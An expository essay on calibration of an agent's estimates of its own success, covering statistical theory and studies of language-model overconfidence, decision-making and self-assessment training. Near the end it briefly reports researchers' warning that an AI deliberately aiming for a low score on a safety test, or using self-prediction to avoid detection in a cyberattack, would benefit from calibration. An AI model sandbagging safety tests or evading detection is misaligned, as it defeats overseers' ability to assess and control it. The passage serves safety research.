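Dawid found this result disturbing. Suppose the agent has attempted 1,000 tasks, each with an estimated 0.7 chance of success, and succeeded at only 500. If the agent is coherent, its next estimate of 0.7 already takes those results into account. Lowering it to about 0.5 to match the record may seem sensible, but would give the same event two probabilities on the same evidence. Dawid concluded that a coherent forecaster can't recalibrate his forecasts in this way. He also objected that the forecaster gives lasting miscalibration a probability of zero, although real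 forecasters are rarely well calibrated. This conflicts with what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which Dawid interprets as forbidding zero probability for anything we can't safely ignore. He advised treating one's own probabilities like the output of a statistical program, and repairing or replacing them if their record is bad. He admitted that this is incoherent and might not improve the forecasts.

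The forecaster's confidence is justified if his prior allows for the process that produces the outcomes. Suppose an agent assumes that its attempts are independent and have the same unknown chance of success, and initially considers every value of that chance equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, its estimate for the next one is (s + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.67 after 7 successes in 10. If the attempts really are independent and have the same chance of success, its estimates will approach that chance.

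If the agent's assumption is wrong, its estimates may still look calibrated overall. Suppose a success follows another success 90% of the time but follows a failure only 10% of the time. The agent succeeds at half its tasks, and its estimates settle near 0.5. But on tasks that come straight after a success, its estimates are still about 0.5, while it succeeds 90% of the time. The theorem allows tasks to be selected this way, so the agent was wrongly certain that its estimates would be calibrated on them.

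Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but did not find it alarming. He argued that coherence is a weak requirement, because someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent. He also objected that the theorem assumes people can work out in advance how they would respond to every possible future discovery, which nobody can do, and that no finite record can strictly contradict a prediction about an infinite one. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further, arguing that long-run frequency is irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event and proposing a definition on which every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. This protects coherence from Dawid's criticism, but we still need a term for what is wrong with the estimates of an agent that loses money on every batch of contracts.

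Feedback is also essential. According to Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), people who assess a set of similar events without learning any of the outcomes should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. An agent's successes are usually not independent, because they depend on the same abilities. For example, suppose the agent with the ten-step plan, whose chance at every step was either 0.99 or 0.81, has to give all its estimates for 100 tasks of the same kind before starting. It should give each of them 0.9, but it will succeed at about 99 or about 81, and it can predict that a total near 90 is unlikely. If it learns each result before estimating the next task, its estimates will soon move close to 0.99 or 0.81.

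An agent can avoid much of Dawid's dilemma by treating its first impression as evidence about its chance of success, rather than as its credence. Suppose it has succeeded at 12 of the 20 tasks for which its first impression was 0.9. By the same formula as before, its credence in succeeding at the next such task should be 13/22, or about 0.59. This is coherent because the agent allowed from the start that its impressions might be biased.

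However, no coherent distribution can be calibrated whatever happens. Dawid had suspected this, and Oakes (1985) proved it in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. In his example, the actual chance of rain depends on the forecast x. It is x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x otherwise. A forecast of 30% makes the chance 80%, and a forecast of 80% makes it 20%, so no forecast can be right. Something similar could happen to an agent's self-estimates if a rival saw them and chose the agent's tasks accordingly. People's confidence in themselves can also change how well they perform.

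Forecasters can protect themselves against an opponent by choosing their forecasts partly at random, so that the opponent has to act before seeing the exact forecast. Gopalan and Hu credit Foster and Vohra with showing in 1998 that a forecaster can make the average calibration error shrink towards zero without any assumptions about the outcomes. Foster and Vohra's method takes about 1,000 times as many rounds to reduce the guaranteed error by a factor of ten.

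### Calibration for particular decisions

An agent often needs to predict more than success or failure. A strategy might achieve its goal, achieve part of it, fail harmlessly or cause damage. Full calibration then means that whenever the agent gives a particular set of probabilities, the outcomes occur with those frequencies. If the agent rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible estimates for two outcomes, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. It would need a separate record of results for each estimate it uses.

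Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, avoid this problem by considering only errors that could affect a decision. They call predictions *decision calibrated*, for a given set of payoffs, if the average loss a decision-maker calculates from them equals her actual average loss. This must hold for every decision rule that would be best under some payoffs in the set. She then knows what average loss to expect, and none of the other rules would give her a lower one.

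Older definitions of calibration are special cases of decision calibration. Confidence calibration, for example, requires only that the predictor's probability for its top answer match how often that answer is right. Zhao and colleagues show that this is equivalent to decision calibration for someone who can answer or say "I don't know", and who loses 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller amount β for not answering. This choice is another form of the contract, with a break-even probability of 1 − β.

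Their main result is that the amount of data needed to check and achieve decision calibration grows only moderately with the number of actions and outcomes. Their algorithm groups predictions by the action they would lead to and searches for the grouping on which predicted and actual outcomes differ most. It then shifts the predictions in each group by the average difference and repeats until the differences are small.

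Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on a classifier that distinguished seven skin conditions with about 90% accuracy. In one example, a hospital used the predictions to decide whether to treat each patient. Before recalibration, the hospital's actual losses were generally much higher than it would have expected. Afterwards, expected and actual losses almost matched, but the decisions improved only slightly across 500 randomly generated sets of payoffs. Recalibration helped less on photographs from up to 1,000 categories. It mainly made losses more predictable, as we should expect if it can't add much information about individual cases.

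If the payoffs are fixed, the requirement is weaker still. For a choice between attempting and declining, the estimates need to pass only two tests: their average must match the success rate among the tasks the agent attempts, and also among those it declines. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers a cautious decision-maker who wants the best guaranteed result and knows only that the forecasts have passed certain tests. If these include a test of this kind for each action, her best policy is to trust the forecasts.

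These tests have to be repeated if the stakes change. Suppose an agent estimates a 0.9 chance of success on half its tasks and 0.6 on the other half, but succeeds at 70% of the first group and 80% of the second. With a break-even probability of 0.5, it correctly attempts them all, and its average estimate of 0.75 matches its overall success rate. If the penalty for failure rises from 1 to 3, the break-even probability becomes 0.75. The agent now wrongly attempts the first group and declines the second, losing an average of 0.2 per task compared with the right choices.

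Even full calibration is not enough if the stakes depend on the type of task. Suppose an agent estimates a 0.7 chance of success on every task, when half are routine tasks at which it succeeds 90% of the time and half are new ones at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If success earns 1 and clients impose a penalty of 2 for failure on the new tasks only, the agent accepts those contracts expecting to earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 on each, but it averages 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. Zhao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that payoffs depend only on the action and the outcome. A stronger condition, *multicalibration*, requires the estimates to be calibrated within each of many chosen groups. If those groups included the routine tasks and the new ones, this agent would have to estimate 0.9 for the former and 0.5 for the latter, and it would decline the bad contracts.

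Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply only to averages. A hospital can predict its average loss over many patients, but it can't promise any one patient that the expected loss is low. Similarly, an agent can rely on calibration when choosing a policy for many contracts, but it may still be badly wrong about the next contract.

### Checking calibration with a limited record

An agent also has to find out whether it is calibrated. Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) proposes measuring miscalibration by the most anyone could lose by trusting the estimates in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. This *calibration decision loss* is at most twice the expected calibration error. A decision-maker would want to know this loss, but no finite record is enough to measure it.

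*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why comparing a predictor with a rule devised in hindsight can't distinguish a perfectly calibrated predictor from a badly calibrated one. Its example is a perfectly calibrated predictor whose estimates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Because every estimate in a sample is different, a rule devised in hindsight could replace each one with the outcome that followed it, and would appear to have predicted everything. If payoffs are 1 minus the squared error, the predictor seems to do worse than this rule by at least 1/9 per case, however large the sample is.

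Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues respond by limiting the rules allowed in hindsight. A reasonable amount of data is enough if the rules can raise or lower estimates but not change their order. It is not enough if the only limit is that small changes in an estimate lead to equally small changes in its replacement. They also give new guarantees for isotonic regression, a standard correction method. It replaces estimates with past success rates and combines neighbouring groups when a higher estimate has a lower success rate. The corrected estimates do about as well as those from any other correction that preserves the order, whatever the payoffs.

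This method would correct the estimates of 0.95 and 0.6 in the earlier example to 1 and 0. But for the agent that succeeds at 70% of the tasks it rates 0.9 and 80% of the tasks it rates 0.6, the method would combine the two groups and assign every task 0.75. It can't use the fact that this agent succeeds more often when its estimate is lower.

Bairaktari and colleagues object to limiting the rules because doing so leaves out some kinds of miscalibration. They instead change how the agent uses its estimates. The agent rounds each estimate to a suitable precision and acts on the rounded value, so many tasks share the same estimate and the agent can check it against their results. With the older version of this approach, a record of 1,000 results supports about 10 different values with an error of roughly 0.1, and a million results support about 100 values with an error of roughly 0.01. Bairaktari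 and colleagues introduce a measure that achieves nearly the best possible accuracy for a given amount of data.

These guarantees don't help much with long shots, because they measure losses on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. In the earlier long shot, payoffs ranged from −1 to 999, so a guarantee of losing no more than 0.01 on that scale allows a loss of 10 in the original units, even though the agent was risking only 1.

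### The optimizer's curse

When an agent compares several strategies and picks the one with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one that it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate this with three alternatives that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so none of them is biased. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that chooses it will be disappointed by that amount on average. The effect is smaller when the true values are further apart. Their 2007 correction changed some of the original figures but not this pattern.

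Smith and Winkler's estimates are unbiased, which is different from being calibrated. Estimates are unbiased if, among strategies with the same true value, they average to that value. They are calibrated if, among strategies with the same estimate, the true values average to that estimate. Suppose the true values of the three strategies vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are as before. Strategies with an estimate of 2 then have an average true value of only 1, because an estimate that high is more likely to come from a good strategy with a lucky error than from an extremely good strategy. The agent should therefore halve all its estimates. The highest of the three averages 1.2 before the correction and 0.6 afterwards, which is also the average true value of the strategy the agent chooses.

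This correction, Smith and Winkler's remedy, uses Bayesian methods to combine each estimate with a prior, and it reduces unreliable estimates more than reliable ones. Suppose the agent estimates a familiar strategy at 1.0, with an error of 0.5, and an untested one at 1.4, with an error of 1. With the same prior, the corrected values are 0.8 and 0.7, so the agent should choose the familiar strategy. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post on the history of the idea, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and an overlapping article published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the alternatives as a group help determine the prior.

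If the strategies are unrelated, calibrating each estimate separately is enough to remove the curse. But several of an agent's strategies often rely on the same ability, and then even calibrated estimates can mislead it. Suppose the agent is equally likely to have or lack an ability it needs for a task, and it has two independent tests for that ability, each right 80% of the time. The chance that it has the ability is 0.8 after a positive result on one test and 0.2 after a negative result, so each test is calibrated when used alone.

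Now suppose the agent runs both tests and believes the higher result. It will say 0.8 whenever at least one test is positive. This happens 96% of the time if it has the ability and 36% of the time if it doesn't, so the true chance is

0.96 / (0.96 + 0.36) ≈ 0.73.

The 0.8 was correct across all cases in which a given test is positive, whatever the other test shows. By taking the higher result, the agent adds cases in which the two tests disagree, where its chance of success is only 0.5. It can correct for this by conditioning on both results.

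| Test results | How often | Higher result | Chance given both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| both positive | 34% | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| one positive, one negative | 32% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| both negative | 34% | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Suppose a contract pays the agent 1 if it has the ability and the agent loses 3 otherwise, so it breaks even if its probability of having the ability is 0.75. If the agent believes the higher of the two results, it accepts 66% of such contracts. It expects to earn 0.2 on each but loses 0.09 on average. If it conditions on both results, it accepts only when both are positive and earns an average of 0.76 per accepted contract.

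### When the prior is wrong or the tasks change

Conditioning on all the evidence removes the curse only if the agent's prior is right. Suppose that only 20% of agents like this one have the ability, but it starts from an even prior. After two positive results, it believes its chance of success is 0.94, when it is actually 0.8. On a contract that pays 1 for success and costs 9 for failure, it needs a 0.9 chance of success to break even. It accepts, expecting to gain 0.41, but loses 1 on average.

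The agent can also misjudge how the tests are related. Suppose its even prior is right, but the second test repeats the mistakes of the first. Two positive results are then no better evidence than one, so the correct probability is 0.8, not the 0.94 the agent calculates by treating the tests as independent. An agent that asks itself the same question in two slightly different ways may easily make this error.

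Finally, an agent's estimates may stop being calibrated when its tasks change. If the earlier agent that gives 0.7 to an equal mixture of routine and new tasks runs out of routine work, it will succeed at only half the tasks to which it gives 0.7, although neither its abilities nor its way of estimating has changed. A multicalibrated agent with separate estimates for the two groups would stay calibrated, since only the mix of tasks has changed. But if it then meets a third kind of task, at which it succeeds 20% of the time, and mistakes it for routine work, it will give those tasks 0.9. It could not have learned of this error from its earlier results, which included no tasks of that kind.

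## How well AI systems estimate and use their own chances of success

An agent that loses money on contracts may misjudge its chances, ignore its own estimates when it decides, or fail to correct them as results come in. These faults need different remedies, but total earnings don't show which ones an agent has. Researchers have therefore asked language models for an estimate, a decision and an attempt at the same task. Almost every model tested overestimates its chances of success. Some also learn little from their failures, but there is little evidence that models' decisions contradict their own estimates.

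### Estimates made before starting

In a simpler experiment, before offering any contracts, Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python problems in one attempt. The prompt included a warning that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. The models then attempted the problems separately. Some of the models can reason privately before answering and could have solved a problem that way before giving an estimate, so the researchers turned this reasoning off.

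Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Overconfidence fell steadily from the least to the most capable Claude model, but showed no trend in the Llama or GPT families. The measure of discrimination was the AUROC, which is the probability that a model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen problem it solved than to a randomly chosen problem it failed. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, which most models beat. Several Llama and GPT models scored higher than most of the Claude models, but scores rose with capability only in the Claude family.

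The newest models in that experiment date from late 2025. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested more recent ones on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. The models included GLM-5.2, which is among the strongest with publicly available weights; Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device; and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. Each model read the task description and estimated its chance of success five times. The researchers averaged these estimates and compared them with the results of up to 32 attempts per task. The table shows roughly what each model predicted, calculated by adding the measured gap between its estimates and its results to its success rate.

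| Model | TBLite: success | predicted | gap | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success | predicted | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 | 22% | 63% | 41 |

On the easier benchmark, TBLite, Tmax-9B is 16 points less overconfident than the model it came from. About 13 of those points come from its higher success rate and only 3 from lower estimates. If Qwen3.5-9B gave every task on the harder benchmark its average estimate of 63%, it would accept every contract that pays 1 for success and costs 1 for failure. That estimate implies an average gain of about 0.25 per contract, but the model would lose about 0.57 on average.

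The average squared error of the estimates on TBLite was 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and about 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. All three models did worse than if they had always stated their own overall success rate s, which would have given an error of s(1 − s), or about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively. Subtracting the gap between each model's average estimate and its success rate from every estimate would lower the errors to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. The separate estimates would then be hardly more accurate than a single overall figure, although a correction that also changed their spread might do better.

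One task in the study involved setting up authentication for a network connection. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its estimate, but Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so its estimates do reflect some of its limits.

Success also depends on the software that passes the model's commands to the computer. Qwen3.5-9B scored 43% on TBLite with one program and 25% with another. The request for an estimate described only the task, so the same estimate could not have been right for both programs. This illustrates the earlier point that an agent has to judge its abilities and circumstances together.

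In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) gave models 490 mathematics questions, ranging from school arithmetic to competition problems, and had them choose whether to solve each one or delegate it to a stronger system. In a separate test, the models answered every question. All the models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose to solve a larger share of the questions than they answered correctly, and some chose to solve nearly all of them.

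This gap is weaker evidence of overconfidence than an inflated probability estimate. A model that accurately estimates a 0.7 chance of success on every question should attempt them all if the break-even probability is 0.5, even though it will get only 70% right.

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied four older models on 316 prediction tasks based on tables of data, such as surveys and medical records. A model's rating of its own skill was a comparatively unreliable guide to how well it would do. The distribution of its predictions was a better guide, even when the researchers did not know which predictions were right.

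### Estimates during a task

An agent should be able to judge a task better once it has done part of it. To test this, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from real software projects. A model could make up to 70 tool calls per problem to run commands or code, and after each call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the models that the test measured the accuracy of these estimates, not success.

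All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest at the tasks, became much less so. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others. Estimates at every step are compared with the same final results, so a calibrated model's average estimate would equal its success rate after both the first tool call and the last. The Sonnet models' average estimate rose further above their success rate, regardless of what they had learned about individual problems.

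Discrimination improved less than the researchers expected. Only four of the ten cases showed significantly higher discrimination after the models submitted their work than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT 4.1, o1, and GPT 5.1 with reasoning off. In the Sonnet models, discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Their estimates rose quickly on problems they would solve, but also rose slowly on problems they would fail, which gradually reduced the difference. Several of these models discriminated much better when the researchers asked them to reconsider after submitting.

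Some of the measured overconfidence may come from the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. When the tests reject a correct solution, a model that reported success looks overconfident.

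These percentages correspond to 82 and 49 problems. If the problems outside the audit are sound, the narrow tests could have lowered a model's measured success rate by at most about 10 percentage points, and all the faults together by at most about 16. The faults can't explain why the Sonnet models' average estimate rose, since the recorded results were the same at every step. But they might explain some of the loss of discrimination, because a model that becomes more confident in a correct solution will seem to get worse at judging itself if the tests reject that solution.

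Other coding benchmarks may have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

### Frontier models from 2026

The largest gap between estimated and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of the problems. The expected calibration error was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between these figures, so its estimates must have been too high at practically every level of confidence. Even so, it more often than not gave higher estimates to the problems it resolved than to those it didn't.

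This gap is not directly comparable with gaps on ordinary benchmarks. The model chose problems on which its own estimates were high, so some overestimation from the optimizer's curse was likely. The researchers also did not fix the amount of effort in advance, and a chance of success is well defined only if we specify how long the agent will keep trying.

In other studies, models judge their own finished work. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents predict their scores on the hidden tests of the ProgramBench benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. They often predicted a score near 80%, and their predictions had little relation to their actual scores. The newer Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it predicted 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

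*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) measured AI models' confidence in their answers to questions. GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. On a contract that paid 1 for a right answer and charged 10 for a wrong one, its reported confidence would imply an average gain of 0.78 per answer, but its actual accuracy would produce an average loss of 0.98. Requiring higher confidence before answering would hardly help, because it reported 90–100% confidence in nearly all its answers. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more, and was close to calibrated under ordinary conditions and mildly too high when the relevant evidence was buried.

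The results for Opus 5 and Fable 5 show that a frontier model need not be overconfident. But both results concern work the model had already done, so they don't show that these models can judge their chances of success before starting a task.

### Whether decisions follow the estimates

The contract experiment tests whether models act on their estimates. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 Python problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They adjusted the problems for two models released later. Nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, can form 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and they used each sequence once. For each contract, a model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether it had gained or lost a dollar.

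To see whether a model's decisions were consistent with its estimates, the researchers grouped the contracts by w, the model's profit so far. In each group, they found the threshold p_T(w) that best separated the estimates on accepted contracts from those on declined ones. These thresholds reproduced nearly all the decisions.

The researchers then worked out what utility function would explain the thresholds. A rational agent whose estimate is exactly at its threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

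p_T(w) · u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T(w)) · u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u(w) is the utility of having made a profit of w. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the other values one at a time. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 at every level of profit. Then u(−1) = −1.5 and u(2) ≈ 1.67. Losing the first dollar lowers utility by 1.5, gaining the first raises it by 1, and gaining the second adds only 0.67.

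By this measure, every model was risk-averse at every level of profit, and its utility always increased with profit. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models approximately maximise expected utility given their estimates, and that they lose money mainly because those estimates are too high.

The support for this conclusion comes from the thresholds, because the utility functions add no further test. Rearranging the equation gives

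u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p_T(w)) / p_T(w)] · [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

The first bracket on the right is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1. Since u(1) is greater than u(0), the calculation always produces a utility function that increases with profit.

A threshold is also easy to fit when a model accepts nearly every contract. If it accepts 95% of them, a threshold of zero reproduces 95% of its decisions. A close fit is more informative for a model that declines many contracts. Even then, the model may have chosen its decision to match its estimate, because each model wrote both in a single reply, with the estimate first.

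The models may seem risk-averse because they discount their own estimates. They were instructed to maximise profit, which would make the break-even probability one half. A model that acted only when its stated estimate reached 0.75 might be risk-averse, or it might be treating its own 0.75 as 0.5. The decisions alone don't show which. Either way, the caution offsets some of the overconfidence, and a model that followed its inflated estimates more literally would earn less.

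### Learning from results

The models also differed in how much they learned from failed contracts. Each could see all its earlier results and had been told that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. GPT 4.1 remained highly overconfident, accepted about as many contracts as before and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates of success somewhat and its acceptance rate much more, to about 50% by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also became much more profitable. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so greater capability did not guarantee better learning.

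Accepting half the contracts is not enough to make a profit. Let a be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and b the share of unsolvable ones. Half of all contracts are solvable, so

average profit per contract = (a − b)/2.

A model that accepted half the contracts at random would earn nothing. A model that accepted all the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones would earn 0.05 per contract. If it raised its threshold until it accepted 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it would earn 0.20 per contract, even with no change in how it ranks them.

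The profitable models improved in roughly this way. Their discrimination increased only slightly, and most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer contracts. Several smaller models became worse at discriminating. Because every order was used once, earlier results showed only that about half the contracts were solvable, which left the models little else to learn. To predict the next result more accurately, a model had to notice which kinds of problem it tended to fail.

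All the models' average estimates stayed above 50% through the ninth contract. That alone does not show a failure to learn, because a rational agent with a lot of earlier experience should not abandon it after eight results. Suppose an agent starts with an estimate of 0.8 and gives it as much weight as ten results. After four successes and four failures, its estimate should be (8 + 4)/(10 + 8) ≈ 0.67. If its estimate fell only to 0.79, the agent would be giving its starting estimate as much weight as about 230 results. Models whose estimates hardly move are therefore treating their starting estimates as if they rested on far more experience than the models are likely to have had with such contracts.

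Models also had unequal opportunities to learn, because a declined contract produced no result. A model that accepted every contract failed half the time, while one that chose well had fewer failures on its record and so less reason to lower its estimates.

Outside an experiment, an agent may have to judge for itself whether it succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues had models assess records of completed terminal tasks. On one task where Qwen3.5-9B had succeeded once in 32 attempts, it rated 31 of the attempts as successes. GLM-5.2 correctly identified the one success from the same 32 records. If Qwen3.5-9B used its own ratings to update its estimate of its own ability, practice at this task would make it more overconfident.

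Barkan and colleagues point out that an AI system aiming for a particular low score on a safety test would score below that target if it overestimated how many questions it could answer. They also warn that a system able to foresee its failures would be more useful for a cyberattack, where failure can lead to detection, and that calibration could improve quickly.

### What training changes

Training can improve a model's assessment of its own ability, but it can also change that ability. Yang and colleagues trained six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide whether to solve a question or delegate it. Each model first answered every training question five times. The researchers labelled a mathematics question solvable if at least one answer was right. This standard is generous because a model with a 0.2 chance of success on each attempt would meet it with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈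 0.67.

The simplest method trained the models to output these labels directly. On average, it cut their accuracy at solving the mathematics questions to about a third. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy fell to 13% of its original level. During similar training on science questions, this model's choices increasingly matched its original abilities rather than its current ones.

Reinforcement learning worked better. The model wrote a short analysis and a choice, and received a reward of 1 if the choice matched the label and −1 otherwise. Its accuracy at solving questions stayed about the same. On the mathematics questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's self-assessment score rose from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. This score averages how accurately and completely the model identifies the questions it should solve and those it should delegate.

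The untrained models' overconfidence initially hindered training. When a model chooses to solve a question every time, each choice gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Yang and colleagues therefore started with questions on which the model's choices varied. Without this first stage, the 8-billion-parameter model still chose to solve 484 of the 490 test questions. Adding the stage reduced that number to 426 and raised the self-assessment score from 0.49 to 0.77.

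A model can also learn how many questions to attempt without learning which ones. After training on explanations written by a stronger model, the 4-billion-parameter model chose to solve 82.4% of the questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its choices were right, fewer than if it had attempted every question. The version trained by reinforcement learning made the right choice 87.8% of the time.

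That version was useful for dividing work between models. It sent 73 of the 490 questions to a much larger model, and together the two models answered 80% correctly. The small model alone answered 69% correctly. Sending the larger model 73 questions chosen at random gave 72%, and sending it every question gave 86%.

Such a model might only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Yang and colleagues gave the trained models 722 programming problems and compared each model's choices with its own success rate and with that of an unrelated model. The correlation between a model's choices and its own success was between 0.22 and 0.32 when the unrelated model's success rate was held constant. The correlation between its choices and the unrelated model's success was between 0.04 and 0.09 when its own success rate was held constant. The trained models had therefore learned something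 about their own abilities, though the correlations are modest.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state its confidence of success at every step of tasks such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house described in text. The training scored each estimate by its squared error against the final result of the attempt, so the agent scored best on average by stating its true probability of success. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent performed the tasks as well as before.

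Discrimination also improved when Hathidara trained the agent on recorded attempts in three environments, with AUROC rising from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did as well or better in two of the three environments. After adjusting for these two factors, Hathidara still found AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with roughly 0.5 before training.

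In live tests, Hathidara separated the agent's ability to recognise hard tasks from its ability to recognise attempts that were going badly. The trained agent could often tell from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task. This kind of training should therefore help an agent more in deciding whether to accept a contract than in deciding whether to abandon an attempt and start again.

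## How a wrong belief about oneself distorts beliefs about the world

An agent that fails more often than it expected can blame its ability, its circumstances or both. Some of the language models in the contract experiment kept giving high estimates of success after repeated failures. An agent that won't lower its opinion of its ability has to explain its failures another way, usually by judging its circumstances to be worse than it had thought. Its beliefs about the world then become wrong too, and the selection rule relies on them as well as on its beliefs about itself.

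*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) gives the example of a team member who overrates himself. When the team does worse than he expected, he decides that his teammates are lazy or untalented and takes more control. The team then does even worse, and his opinion of them falls again.

### Disappointment, blame and worse results

In their model, the agent takes an action e in each period and produces an output of

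Q(e, a, φ) + noise,

where a is its ability and φ is a fixed feature of its surroundings that it can't observe, such as the quality of its teammates. Output rises with both a and φ. Each state φ has one best action, and a better state calls for a higher action. The agent starts with a sound prior about the state, updates it by Bayes' rule and takes whichever action it expects to produce the most in the current period. Its only mistake is that it is certain its ability is ã, when its true ability A is lower.

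In terms of the selection rule, the agent gives all its credence to one wrong value of c. Bayes' rule can't raise a credence from zero, so no result will change the agent's mind about its ability, and it attributes every persistent surprise to the state of the world.

One version of the model has the output function

Q(e, a, φ) = a + φ − L(e − φ),

where L is the loss from an action that doesn't match the state. Let the true ability and the true state both be 0, so that the best action is 0 and produces 0 on average. The agent believes that its ability is 1. Each unit of mismatch costs 0.8. (Heidhues and colleagues use a smooth loss function with a slope below 1. A straight line is close to this and keeps the arithmetic simple.)

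The agent begins with action 0 and repeats it until it knows its average output. It expected 1 but gets 0. A state φ below 0 would lower output directly and would also make action 0 unsuitable, lowering output further. In that state, the agent would expect 1 + φ + 0.8φ = 1 + 1.8φ, which equals 0 when φ is −0.56. The agent therefore concludes that the state is −0.56 and changes its action to match. But the state is still 0, so the new action lowers average output by 0.44, and output again falls short of what the agent expected.

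| Action | Output expected | Output received | State that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.56 |
| −0.56 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −1.05 |
| −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.84 | −1.49 |
| −1.49 | −0.49 | −1.19 | −1.88 |
| … | … | … | … |
| −5 | −4 | −4 | −5 |

Each disappointment is eight ninths as large as the one before. The process ends at −5, where the agent expects −4 and gets −4, so it has no remaining reason to change its mind. Overestimating its ability by 1 has left it 4 worse off in every period.

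Heidhues and colleagues call this end point a *stable belief*. If e*(φ) is the best action for state φ, and Φ is the true state, the agent's average surprise when it believes φ is

Γ(φ) = Q(e*(φ), A, Φ) − Q(e*(φ), ã, φ).

Γ(φ) is what the agent produces minus what it expects to produce. A belief φ is stable when Γ(φ) = 0. In the example, Γ(φ) = −0.8|φ| − (1 + φ), which is zero only at φ = −5.

The rounds in the table simplify the model, in which the agent revises its action every period. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the agent's belief still reaches the stable belief with probability 1. They show that when the agent eventually rules out some states, this limits the actions it will take in the long run and therefore the results it can see. Those limits rule out further states, until only one is left.

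The agent would do better if it couldn't act on what it learned. With its action fixed at 0, its belief would stop at −0.56 and its output would stay at 0. It would be wrong about both its ability and the state but would predict its output correctly, which is all it needs to compare the task with an outside option.

### Why underconfidence does less harm

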